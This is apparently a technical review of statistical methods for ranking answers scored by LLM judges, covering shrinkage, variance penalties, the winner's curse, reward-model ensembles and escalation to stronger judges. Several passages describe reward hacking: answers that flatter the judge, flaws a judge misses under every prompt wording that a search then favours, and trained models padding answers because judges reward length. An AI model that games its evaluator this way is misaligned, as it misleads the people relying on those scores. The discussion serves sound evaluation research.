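A penalty lowers every uncertain score. Shrinkage instead pulls an uncertain score towards the average, which may mean raising it. The evaluator starts with a prior, a description of how good answers of this kind usually are, and combines it with the scores:

shrunk score = w × mean + (1 − w) × prior mean,

where w = prior variance/(prior variance + squared standard error).

If errors are normally distributed and the prior is correct, the shrunk score is the answer's expected quality given its scores, leaving aside shared bias. Suppose the prior mean is 6 and the prior variance is 1, so most answers deserve between 4 and 8. For A, the squared standard error is 0.2/5 = 0.04, so w is 1/1.04 = 0.96 and the shrunk score is 7.73. For B, the squared standard error is 0.54, so w is 0.65 and the shrunk score is 7.43. C has no measured error, so its score stays at 7.00, and the ranking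 is A, B, C.

Suppose answer D has a mean of 4 and the same spread as B. Shrinkage raises its score to 4.70, while subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to 2.36. The results differ because shrinkage gives the best single guess of the answer's quality, whereas the penalty gives a cautious figure that the quality is likely to exceed. More uncertainty always lowers the cautious figure. But when a score is unreliable and far below average, it is probably low partly by chance, so the best guess is higher than the score.

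Shrinkage can reverse the order of poor answers. If answer E gets 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5, its mean is 4.6 and its shrunk score is 4.68, just below D's 4.70. D ranks higher despite its lower mean because there is more reason to think it was underrated. No rule that subtracts dispersion can put D ahead of E.

For answers above the average, shrinkage works much like a variance penalty. It lowers A's score by 0.07 and B's by 0.77, as would a variance penalty with λ = 0.35 for A and λ = 0.29 for B. The reduction depends on how far the mean is above the average as well as on the uncertainty, so no single λ matches it for every answer.

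The ranking depends on the prior. B would rank above A if the prior variance were more than 2.2, or if the prior mean were more than about 7. With many answers, the evaluator can estimate the prior mean as the average of all the answers' means, and the prior variance as the variance of those means minus the average squared standard error.

The result also depends on how well the evaluator knows each answer's standard error. C's true standard error may not be zero, even though its five scores are identical. If the evaluator uses the average of the three variances for every answer, w is 0.84 for all three, and the shrunk scores are 7.84 for B, 7.51 for A and 6.84 for C. B stays ahead of A because shrinking every score by the same proportion never changes the order. A overtakes B only if the evaluator believes that B's scores are less stable than A's. B's variance is 13.5 times A's, which exceeds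 the ratio of 9.6 needed for significance with five prompts each, but the test is less reliable if the evaluator picked this pair from a large set because their spreads looked so different.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested shrinkage on models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the software scored several rewrites on a small set of questions and considered adopting the best one. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the average rewrite was 5.0 percentage points higher than their advantage on held-out questions. After shrinkage, the average measured advantage was within 0.6 points of the held-out one. However, the better estimates did not reliably improve the choice of rewrites, and over whole runs a rule based on shrunk scores did no better than accepting the best-scoring rewrite whenever it beat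 the current instructions.

### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

When a judge scores two answers under the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one answer's score from the other's under each prompt. B's scores minus A's are 2, 1, −2, 2 and −1. The mean difference is 0.4, the standard deviation of the differences is 1.82, and the standard error is 1.82/√5 = 0.81. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −1.9 to 2.7, so these five prompts don't show which answer is better. If the mean and standard deviation of the differences stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 80 prompts for the interval to exclude zero.

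A scores 0.8 higher than C on average, with a standard error of 0.2 and an interval from 0.2 to 1.4. B scores 1.2 higher than C on average, but the interval runs from −0.8 to 3.2, which includes zero. The scores therefore support ranking only A above C.

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a way to report a ranking when the order is uncertain. The method tests whether a new model scores higher or lower than each existing model, using Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several tests. The number of models that are clearly better determines the new model's highest possible rank, and the number that are clearly worse determines its lowest. For the three answers, this gives ranks of 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C. Listing the order only as B, A, C would omit the fact that B could hold any of the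 three ranks.

An evaluator who needs a definite order can make more judge calls on the answers whose scores are uncertain. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) divides a fixed number of calls among answers according to how variable their scores are, so B would get more calls than A or C. If the extra calls use new prompts, the evaluator should also run those prompts on the answers being compared with B. Otherwise, differences in prompt severity no longer cancel.

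Differences in prompt severity can distort a dispersion penalty even when every answer is scored with every prompt. If prompt 3 had raised each answer's score by two points, A would have scored 8, 8, 10, 7 and 8; B, 10, 9, 8, 9 and 7; and C, 7, 7, 9, 7 and 7.

| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | A | B | C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 7.35 | 6.56 | 7.00 | A, C, B |
| Prompt 3 two points more generous | 7.10 | 7.46 | 6.51 | B, A, C |

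B moves from last to first, although the gap between any two answers under each prompt is unchanged. The generous prompt brings B's lowest score closer to its others and makes the scores of A and C under that prompt outliers. The differences between B and A are still 2, 1, −2, 2 and −1, so a paired comparison gives the same result. Before applying a penalty or shrinkage, the evaluator should therefore centre the scores by prompt, ideally using many more than three answers.

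### When a penalty makes sense

A penalty is reasonable when overrating an answer does more harm than underrating it. Suppose the answers are drafts of a medical leaflet, and a draft that deserves less than 6 could hurt someone. Based on the five scores alone, B's mean over all rephrasings has about a 2% chance of being below 6, and A's has almost no chance. Choosing B gains 0.4 points on average, so A is the better choice if publishing a draft below 6 does more harm than losing 20 points of quality (0.4/0.02).

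The size of the penalty can also be based on how much worse it is to overrate an answer than to underrate it. If overrating an answer by a point is c times as bad as underrating it by a point, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the value that the true score has a 1/(1 + c) chance of falling below. For a normal distribution and c = 3, that is 0.67 standard errors below the mean. The one-sided 95% bound corresponds to c = 19, which is more cautious than many uses require.

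A penalty can also help when the evaluator picks the highest of many noisy scores, as in best-of-n selection, because this favours overrated answers. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option's estimated value is too high on average even if the individual estimates are unbiased. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, when the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about 2 with thirty. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original simulations and confirms that the effect shrinks as the true values move further apart.

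Hu and Tang's model gives the size of the effect when the options differ in quality. If all the scores are equally noisy, the winner's score is too high by an average of

κ × noise variance/√(quality variance + noise variance),

where κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. With a quality variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.54, like B's squared standard error, the winner of 4 answers is overrated by 0.45 points and the winner of 16 by 0.77.

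If all the scores are equally noisy, the answer with the highest score is still the best choice, and the evaluator needs to correct only its score. The best choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. Nine of the boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The tenth label reads 50 and has no error, so that box holds the most coins even though five others have higher labels.

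Shrinkage correctly ranks the 60 just below the reliable 50. The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes. So w is 5/71.5 = 0.07, and the 60 shrinks to about 49.4.

Hu and Tang show that, under their assumptions, choosing the largest shrunk value maximises the expected true gain in a single decision. An evaluator without a good prior can use a penalty as a rough substitute for shrinkage. This works because nearly all candidates for first place are above average, where shrinkage, like the penalty, lowers uncertain scores. If the prior describes the pool from which the answers came, shrinkage needs no added selection penalty. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) explains that a Bayesian analysis needs no further adjustment for selection if the true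 values and the data are both random draws from the assumed model, but does need one if the true values stay fixed and only the data vary.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction also depends on the evaluator's goal. It distinguishes three goals, including estimating the value of the chosen option and minimising regret (the loss from not choosing the best one). A benchmark team that wants to publish the winner's score needs a correction even if it doesn't change which answer wins.

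Penalizing dispersion also helps against answers that exploit the judge. Suppose an answer flatters the judge, and the flattery works under three prompts but fails under two, giving scores of 10, 10, 10, 4 and 4. Its mean of 7.6 is higher than C's, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to 4.3. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use this argument to justify subtracting uncertainty from a reward model's scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also selects answers by a lower bound on the reward. Neither paper measures uncertainty by rewording a prompt. Penalizing dispersion across rephrasings does not protect against a trick that works under every wording.

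### When a penalty does harm

Suppose a website shows one answer to each of thousands of questions, and a point gained on one question makes up for a point lost on another. To maximize average quality, the evaluator should choose the answer with the highest expected quality, whatever its uncertainty. This is the answer with the highest shrunk score, or the highest mean if all the scores are about equally reliable. If a penalty for uncertainty makes the evaluator pick an answer with an expected quality of 7.8 over one with 8.2, the website loses an average of 0.4 points each time.

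The same applies to comparing the average quality of two models. Subtracting a penalty from each answer's score would disadvantage a model whose answers are harder to score consistently, even if they are just as good.

Penalizing variance also distorts rankings near the ends of the scale, where scores have less room to vary. If five prompts shift every answer by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, but scores must stay between 1 and 10, answers near either end will vary less than those in the middle and receive smaller penalties.

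| Deserved score | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 9.4 | 0.89 |

With λ = 1, the best and worst answers lose 0.89 points and the middle two lose 1.58, even though the wording has the same effect on all four. At the bottom of the scale, the penalty halves the gap between the answers that deserve a 1 and a 3, from 1.4 points to 0.7. At the top, it can favour overrated answers. In the study by Son and colleagues, the Qwen judges gave many solutions scores near 10. An overrated answer that repeatedly scores 10 has almost no dispersion, so the penalty widens its lead over answers in the middle of the scale. One partial remedy is to penalise only the dispersion that exceeds the typical amount for answers with a similar mean.

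Good answers may also be hard to score because they are unusual. A judge might give an original proof a 10 when the prompt draws attention to its logic, but a 6 when the prompt makes the judge look for the standard steps. The penalty then favours a conventional answer that scores similarly under every prompt. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method of avoiding atypical answers because it also blocked slightly unusual answers that were better.

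Human graders can also disagree sharply about a reasonable answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave scores of 1, 7 and 8 to the same answer to a Thai bar exam question. They disagreed about a point that the regulations do not address. Subtracting one standard deviation from their mean of 5.3 would give 1.5, close to the harshest examiner's score. The study's three main LLM judges scored the answer between 5.5 and 6, so a small spread between judges did not mean the answer was uncontroversial. Where a wide spread reflects a real disagreement about standards, the evaluator should resolve or report the disagreement instead of subtracting the spread from the mean.

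### Choosing λ from labelled data

An evaluator who has human grades for some of the answers can estimate λ. One method is linear regression, which finds the numbers a, b and c that bring

a + b × mean − c × standard deviation

as close as possible to the human grades. If b is positive, ranking answers by this formula is the same as ranking them by mean − (c/b) × standard deviation, so λ = c/b. If the fitted formula is 0.5 + 0.8 × mean − 0.2 × standard deviation, for example, λ is 0.25 and B stays ahead of A. An estimate near zero, or below it, means that the data give no reason for a penalty.

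For best-of-n selection, the evaluator can instead try a range of values for λ and keep the one whose selected answers get the highest human grades. The evaluator then needs to test that value on new questions, because its score was the highest of several noisy ones and will overstate how well it works.

Estimating λ takes many labels if dispersion adds only a little information to the mean. If the correlation between dispersion and human grades has a magnitude of 0.2 after accounting for the mean, an evaluator needs about 200 graded answers for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the magnitude is 0.1, the evaluator needs about 800. The estimate of λ also applies only to the judge, scale and number of prompts that produced it. With fewer prompts, the standard deviation is noisier, so the regression will give it less weight.

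Without labels, the evaluator has to choose the weights some other way. Ba and colleagues, for example, weight their risk percentiles equally, which assumes that each signal is equally informative.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled data to determine how much weight dispersion gets. Its method, LACE, estimates how accurate a model is on different kinds of question, such as easy and hard mathematics problems. LACE needs correct labels for only a few questions but uses six auxiliary signals for every question. Two of these are the variance and mean of a judge's scores over three paraphrased prompts. The other four are the model's stated confidence and the results of comparing its answer with those of three other models.

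For each kind of question, the estimate is

average label − β × (average signal in the labelled set − average signal in the full set),

with one such correction for each signal. The coefficient β describes how accuracy changes with the signal. Suppose a model gets 60% of the labelled questions right, the average dispersion there is half a standard deviation lower than in the full set, and accuracy falls by 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of dispersion. The labelled questions were easier than usual by this measure, so the estimate drops by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points to 55%.

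In LACE, the regression that estimates β can give dispersion a positive, negative or near-zero coefficient, so high dispersion doesn't always count against an answer. The coefficient can also differ between easy and hard questions. The regression's λ, fixed at 0.3, is not the weight on dispersion but a ridge penalty that keeps the coefficients from becoming too large when there are few labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on three models and eight benchmarks with 500 questions each, using 50, 100 or 200 labels and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Its average squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than that of an estimate from the labels alone. Removing the three comparison signals reduced this improvement factor to between 42% and 52% of its original value. Removing just the judge's mean score, stated confidence or dispersion left 74% to 89% of it. That range covers all three removals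 at every number of labels, so removing dispersion reduced the factor by somewhere between 11% and 26%.

Dispersion therefore added some information beyond the other signals, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it alone or with only the mean score. The three prompts differ in more than wording, because one instructs the judge to consider the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Each prompt ran only once per answer, so the variance also includes noise from run to run. LACE estimates a model's accuracy over groups of questions, so its results don't show whether subtracting dispersion from the mean would rank individual answers better.

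## Tests of rules that penalise, discard or re-judge unstable scores

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of subtracting the spread of scores across rephrased judge prompts from their mean. The closest experiments use the spread of scores that one judge might give under one prompt, disagreement between different judges, or disagreement between separately trained reward models. Some penalise unstable scores, while others discard them or collect more judgments.

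### How to test such a rule

A ranking rule is useful if it picks better answers. The natural test is to generate several answers to each question, let the rule pick one, and check its picks against human grades or known correct answers. Many evaluators instead report the correlation between judge scores and human grades over a whole dataset, which can be high even if the judge is bad at choosing between answers to the same question.

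Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. Each answer already had a reference score. The overall correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each question's average from both sets. Landesberg also measured how much the judge's picks improved on random ones:

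recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks).

Recovery was only 21%, so the judge missed most of the possible gain.

The overall correlation was higher because it mostly reflects differences between questions. A judge can give higher scores on easy questions, which every model answers well, without correctly identifying the best of the four answers to each question. Differences between questions made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement within questions therefore contributed only about 0.06 (0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19)) to the overall correlation of 0.47.

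A dispersion penalty could pass the wrong test for the same reason. Suppose hard questions get worse answers, and the scores of those answers also vary more between wordings. Subtracting dispersion then lowers the scores on hard questions, which raises the overall correlation. But if all four answers to a question lose the same amount, the rule picks the same answer as before.

Ties can also make a penalty look more useful than it is. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same question tied. Some studies, such as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, count a tie for first place as an error. A penalty would then raise accuracy even if dispersion were pure noise, because two answers with the same mean rarely have the same standard deviation, so the penalty would break most ties. Breaking ties at random under every rule avoids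 this problem.

Comparing answers directly may help more than any adjustment to tied scores. Landesberg asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of the pairs were easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and the advantage was less consistent when the judge chose among four answers.

To test the penalty fairly, an evaluator would score every answer with, say, five rephrasings, then compare mean − λ × standard deviation with both the mean of the same five scores and the mean of five runs of one prompt. The evaluator should choose λ on one set of questions and report results on another. Du and colleagues used a related design for choosing task prompts, picking a prompt on all but one of their evaluation runs and testing it on the remaining one. With judges, an evaluator could pick an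 answer using four rephrasings and check its score under the fifth. That would show whether the choice is stable but not whether it is right, since all five wordings may share an error.

The test needs many questions, because the two rules will often pick the same answer. If the penalty's pick is better 55% of the time when the rules differ, an evaluator needs about 780 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the 5% significance level. If the rules differ on a fifth of questions, the test needs about 3,900 questions in total.

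### Penalising the spread of one judge's scores

Wang and colleagues tested a penalty calculated from the probabilities that a judge gives to each possible score under a single prompt. They subtracted the downside deviation from the mean score, rather than the standard deviation. The downside deviation counts only the scores below the mean. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 50% to a 9, 25% to a 7 and 25% to a 3. The mean is 7, and only the 3 falls below it, by 4 points. The downside deviation is √(0.25 × 4²) = 2, so the penalised score is 5. The standard deviation is 2.4, because it also counts the 9.

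The judges had to identify the better of two answers to the same question, so the test measures the right ability. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation first. RewardBench supplied 2,985 pairs, and MT-Bench supplied 1,132 pairs on which the human graders were unanimous. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, counting a tie as half a correct choice.

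| Score used for the comparison | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely score | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Mean − downside deviation | 88.4 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| First percentile | 84.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 |

Replacing the most likely score with the mean raised accuracy by 2.7 to 9.6 points. Adding the penalty then changed it by −0.1 to +0.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion can help, but only slightly.

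Ranking answers by the first percentile is similar to ranking them by their lowest score, because the first percentile is roughly the lowest score that the judge gives at least a 1% chance. It did worse than ranking by the mean in all four tests, largely because the first percentile is always a whole number, which often produces ties. On RewardBench, it tied on 16% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama. The mean picked the better answer in about two thirds of those pairs, so using it to break the ties would recover about 2.6 of the 3.7 points lost relative to the mean for GPT-4o and all of the 3.3 lost for Llama. Anyone who ranks answers by their lowest score should also use the mean to break ties.

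These results don't establish how a penalty on score variation across rephrasings would perform. The spread of scores under one prompt corresponds to repeat noise, and an answer with little repeat noise may still get different scores when the wording changes. The spread also depends on how the prompt asks for the score. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning first, its average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a penalty would have little to subtract. The study also used only one penalty weight, and another might work better.

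### Penalties on separately trained reward models

Earlier work on reward models had already used the idea of penalising disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied overoptimisation, which happens when software searches too hard for answers with a high reward. The answers improve at first, but beyond some point their true quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

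Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human graders to measure true quality cheaply. For each of 46,000 instructions, this model labelled which of two answers was better. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

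They then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers per question using the mean of the five rewards, the lowest of the five, or the mean minus 0.5 times the variance. Compared with the average single reward model, the three rules improved the quality of the final choice by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with some labels reversed. Because the mean also improved results, these gains alone are not evidence for a penalty. However, the other two rules showed no overoptimisation, whereas the mean did when some labels were reversed.

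Coste and colleagues also used the rewards to train a model by reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced quality.

In the training runs with noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the model trained on their mean, but rose only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty evidently helped because training on the mean was moving the model towards answers that some reward models overrated and others didn't. The exact penalty weight mattered little, and four or five reward models were usually enough.

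Five rephrasings of one judge prompt are a weaker safeguard than five reward models. The reward models were trained separately, so the reversed labels affected each one differently, and an answer that one overrated often got a lower reward from another. A judge has the same parameters under every wording, so anything it learned wrongly can affect all five scores. Reward models also have no fixed maximum score, so their scores don't lose dispersion as a judge's do near the top of its scale.

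### Discarding scores that disagree

Discarding unstable scores suits training and best-of-n selection better than leaderboards. A training run can skip an answer with an unstable score, and best-of-n selection can choose from the remaining answers. A leaderboard that drops unstable answers compares models on a different set of questions, probably an easier one. The majority requirement of Subasic and colleagues has this drawback, since it left many items without a score.

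Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested discarding ratings during training when judges disagreed. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical questions, using ratings from LLM judges as rewards. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and two judges from different companies rated each answer against the same rubric. If the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the software replaced the answer's reward with the average of the rewards it had kept for that question, so that the answer had no effect on training.

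Some runs also gave more weight to confident judges. The software computed each judge's expected rating and its variance from the probabilities the judge assigned to each rating, then weighted the judge by 1/(1 + variance). If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other has an expected rating of 3 with a variance of 1, their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is then (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or about 3.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

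The table shows how the trained models scored on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone (the best of five single judges) | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| The same, with discarding | 0.347 |
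| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, with discarding | 0.364 |

The plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. Weighting by confidence didn't beat the best single judge either, but adding the discarding step did. The 95% interval for the best combination, 0.353 to 0.374, lies above the intervals for all the single judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied some of the rewards and also graded the results, so Liu and colleagues had the answers regraded by a model from another company, which also ranked this combination first.

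Other results in the study suggest the benefit of discarding is less dependable. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, discarding without the confidence weights gave a score of 0.295, well below what either judge achieved alone. In another run, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and the second judge only flagged disagreements, which raised the score from 0.339 to just 0.342. On science questions, the full method's advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

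The threshold also had an erratic effect. The next table gives scores for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on 1,000 HealthBench questions.

| Disagreement allowed, as a share of the scale | Answers discarded | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 0% | 0.314 |
| 35% | 2% | 0.273 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.330 |
| 25% | 9% | 0.301 |
| 15% | 14% | 0.251 |

There is no obvious reason why discarding 2% of answers would do much harm when discarding 5% helps, so part of the pattern may be chance variation between training runs. The study's intervals for HealthBench don't include this variation because they reflect only the choice of questions. Results on separate questions did confirm the 30% threshold for the best combination, which scored 0.365 on the half of the questions used to choose the threshold and 0.362 on the other half.

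Much of the disagreement came from one judge being more lenient. In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the software discarded about 25% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. The same could happen with rephrasings if one prompt leads the judge to give lower scores than the others do. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before measuring disagreement would keep a difference in average scores from triggering the filter.

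Discarding can also remove a correct low rating. In one of these cases, the rubric required an answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the answer concluded that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek's rating was clearly closer to the rubric, but the model learned nothing from it because it was discarded.

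### Predicting when one prompt is enough

An evaluator can re-judge an answer instead of penalising or discarding its unstable score, but using five wordings of the judge prompt for every answer takes five times as many judge calls as using one. Subasic and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when one wording is enough. It is based on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the judges. The classifier reads the conversation and the judge prompt, then predicts whether the score from that prompt would match the score given by at least three of the five wordings. If it predicts a match, the evaluator keeps the first score. Otherwise, the judge also scores the answer under the other wordings.

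Even without a classifier, the evaluator can stop after three wordings if they all give the same score, because the other two can't change the majority. On tasks with more than two possible scores, the first three agreed in 38% of cases, so the average is 0.38 × 3 + 0.62 × 5, or about 4.2 calls instead of 5.

Subasic and colleagues report that the classifier reduces the average to about two calls. It correctly recognised 69.4% of one class of cases in a test on 73,925 examples, and the calculation assumes that 69.4% of all answers need one call while the rest need 4.2:

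0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.2 ≈ 2.

But 69.4% is the share recognised within one class, not of all answers. On tasks with more than two possible scores, the original prompt matched the majority in only 44% of cases, which means far fewer answers can safely be scored with a single call.

The error rates are also ambiguous because the main text and the appendix define the two classes in opposite ways. The classifier recognised 85.1% of one class and 69.4% of the other. Combining each definition with the 44% gives the following results.

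| | Definition in the main text | Definition in the appendix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unstable cases wrongly accepted after one call | 15% | 31% |
| Stable cases sent for unnecessary calls | 31% | 15% |
| Average calls per answer | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Share of accepted scores that don't match a majority | 22% | 31% |

The saving compared with five calls is therefore probably 40% to 50%, not 60%. Somewhere between a fifth and a third of the scores accepted after one call would not match a majority. On yes/no tasks, the original prompt matched the majority 94.7% of the time, so a simpler policy is to use one prompt for those tasks and several for the rest.

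### Spending more calls on unstable answers

Instead of deciding once whether to continue, an evaluator can spread a fixed number of calls unevenly. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* always gives the next call to the answer with the largest

variance of its scores / number of calls so far,

which is the squared standard error of its mean. Over many calls, each answer's share becomes proportional to its variance. If two answers have variances of 0.2 and 2.7, the second gets 27 calls for every 2 that the first gets. The aim is to make the worst error among all the estimated means as small as possible.

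The variances are unknown at the start, so the method first gives every answer the same number of calls. It then uses an upper estimate of each variance, in case the first few scores were close together by chance. But this estimate is a multiple of the observed variance, so an answer whose first scores were all identical keeps an estimate of zero and gets no further calls until every other answer's estimate is also zero.

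The experiment used 1,000 answers and two small judge models, which rated helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness with 50,000 calls, the worst error was 0.41 points if the calls were divided equally and 0.27 with the adaptive method. Dividing 100,000 calls equally gave a worst error of 0.29. The paper concludes that the adaptive method needs about half as many calls for the same error, but this was true in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, the adaptive method's error with 50,000 calls was higher than that of equal division with 100,000.

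The savings require far more calls than most evaluators make. The initial stage took about 20 calls per answer, and the budgets were 50 and 100. An evaluator using five rephrasings would have no calls left to reallocate. The errors are also measured from the judge's own long-run average under an unchanged prompt, so the experiment shows how to estimate that average efficiently, not how to find the score an answer deserves.

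A third option is to send answers with unstable scores to a stronger judge. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. A cheap judge, GPT-5.4 mini, scored each answer eight times with the same prompt, and the spread of those scores determined how much to use the more expensive GPT-5.4. The spread predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance).

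| Method | Correct choices | Cost relative to one GPT-5.4 call per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, one call | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, mean of eight calls | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 calls allocated by spread, low budget | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| Scores of both models blended according to spread | 80.2% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4, mean of eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0 |

Averaging eight scores from the cheap judge worked better than the low-budget escalation and cost less. The paper recommends neither of the two methods based on spread, though their figures come from only about 340 test questions and are each uncertain by 4 to 5 points. In another of the paper's tests, replacing only the unstable scores with the stronger judge's scores rarely changed which of the four answers won. This can also make the comparison unfair, since one judge may be more lenient than the other. An evaluator who escalates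 should therefore have the stronger judge score all the answers still in contention.

### When a search finds the errors that every wording shares

More calls to the same judge cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for choosing the best of many answers. They divide each judge's error into a part common to the whole panel and a part of its own. Averaging over J judges leaves an error with variance

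V(common) + V(own)/J,

while the expected disagreement between the judges is V(own) × (J − 1)/J, which leaves out the common part.

A panel whose scores disagree more can therefore be more accurate. Suppose five wordings of one judge prompt share an error with variance 1, and each wording adds its own error with variance 0.5. The average of their scores has an error variance of 1.1, and their expected disagreement is 0.4. Five unrelated judges might share an error with variance 0.1 and each add their own error with variance 2. Their expected disagreement is four times as large, at 1.6, but the error variance of their average is 0.5.

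Afrin and Shihab also calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. For the five wordings, ρ is 1/1.5, or 0.67, so they are worth 1.36 independent judges. A hundred wordings would be worth only 1.49. Rephrasings are especially exposed to this problem because they share the model, its training data and whatever it doesn't know. Different judge models can share errors too, but they at least have the chance to make different ones.

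The common error matters more as the search gets larger. If extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution, the chosen answer is overrated on average by at most √(2v × ln K), where K is the number of answers and v is the error variance of the panel's average. This limit leaves out any bias that is equal for all answers to the question, because such bias can't affect the choice. For the five wordings, the limit is 1.7 points with 4 answers, 2.5 with 16 and 3.9 with 1,000. An unlimited number of wordings would lower the last figure only to 3.7.

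A dispersion penalty can make such a search worse. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw that the judge misses under every wording, and these answers always get a 9, while the best sound answers get a mix of 8s and 9s. The chance that the candidates include at least one flawed answer is 4% with 4 candidates, 15% with 16 and 63% with 100. When they do, the flawed answer already has the highest mean score, and the penalty increases its lead over the sound answers because its scores don't vary.

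In training, the model can learn to produce the flaw more often. The limits above also apply to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero for the new answers the search proposes. A model that keeps using a trick it has found violates that condition.

Four judges used in Liu and colleagues' medical training runs probably shared a preference for longer answers. The untrained model's answers averaged about 1,600 characters, and training with any one of the four judges raised the average to between 3,000 and 4,700. Disagreement between these judges would give little warning of the trend, since all four rewarded models that wrote more. The extra length wasn't necessary for quality. When the researchers added a length penalty to the training with GPT-4o-mini, answers averaged about 1,800 characters and scored 0.314, compared with 0.296 without the penalty.

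Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores alone can't reveal its common error, so the evaluator needs an outside reference. If the reference is a stronger judge, its errors distort the measurement. Whenever the reference rates an answer too low, every judge on the panel seems to rate it too high by the same amount, which looks like an error they share. If the panel's common error has a variance of 1 and the reference has an independent error with a variance of 0.5, the common error appears to have a variance of 1.5.

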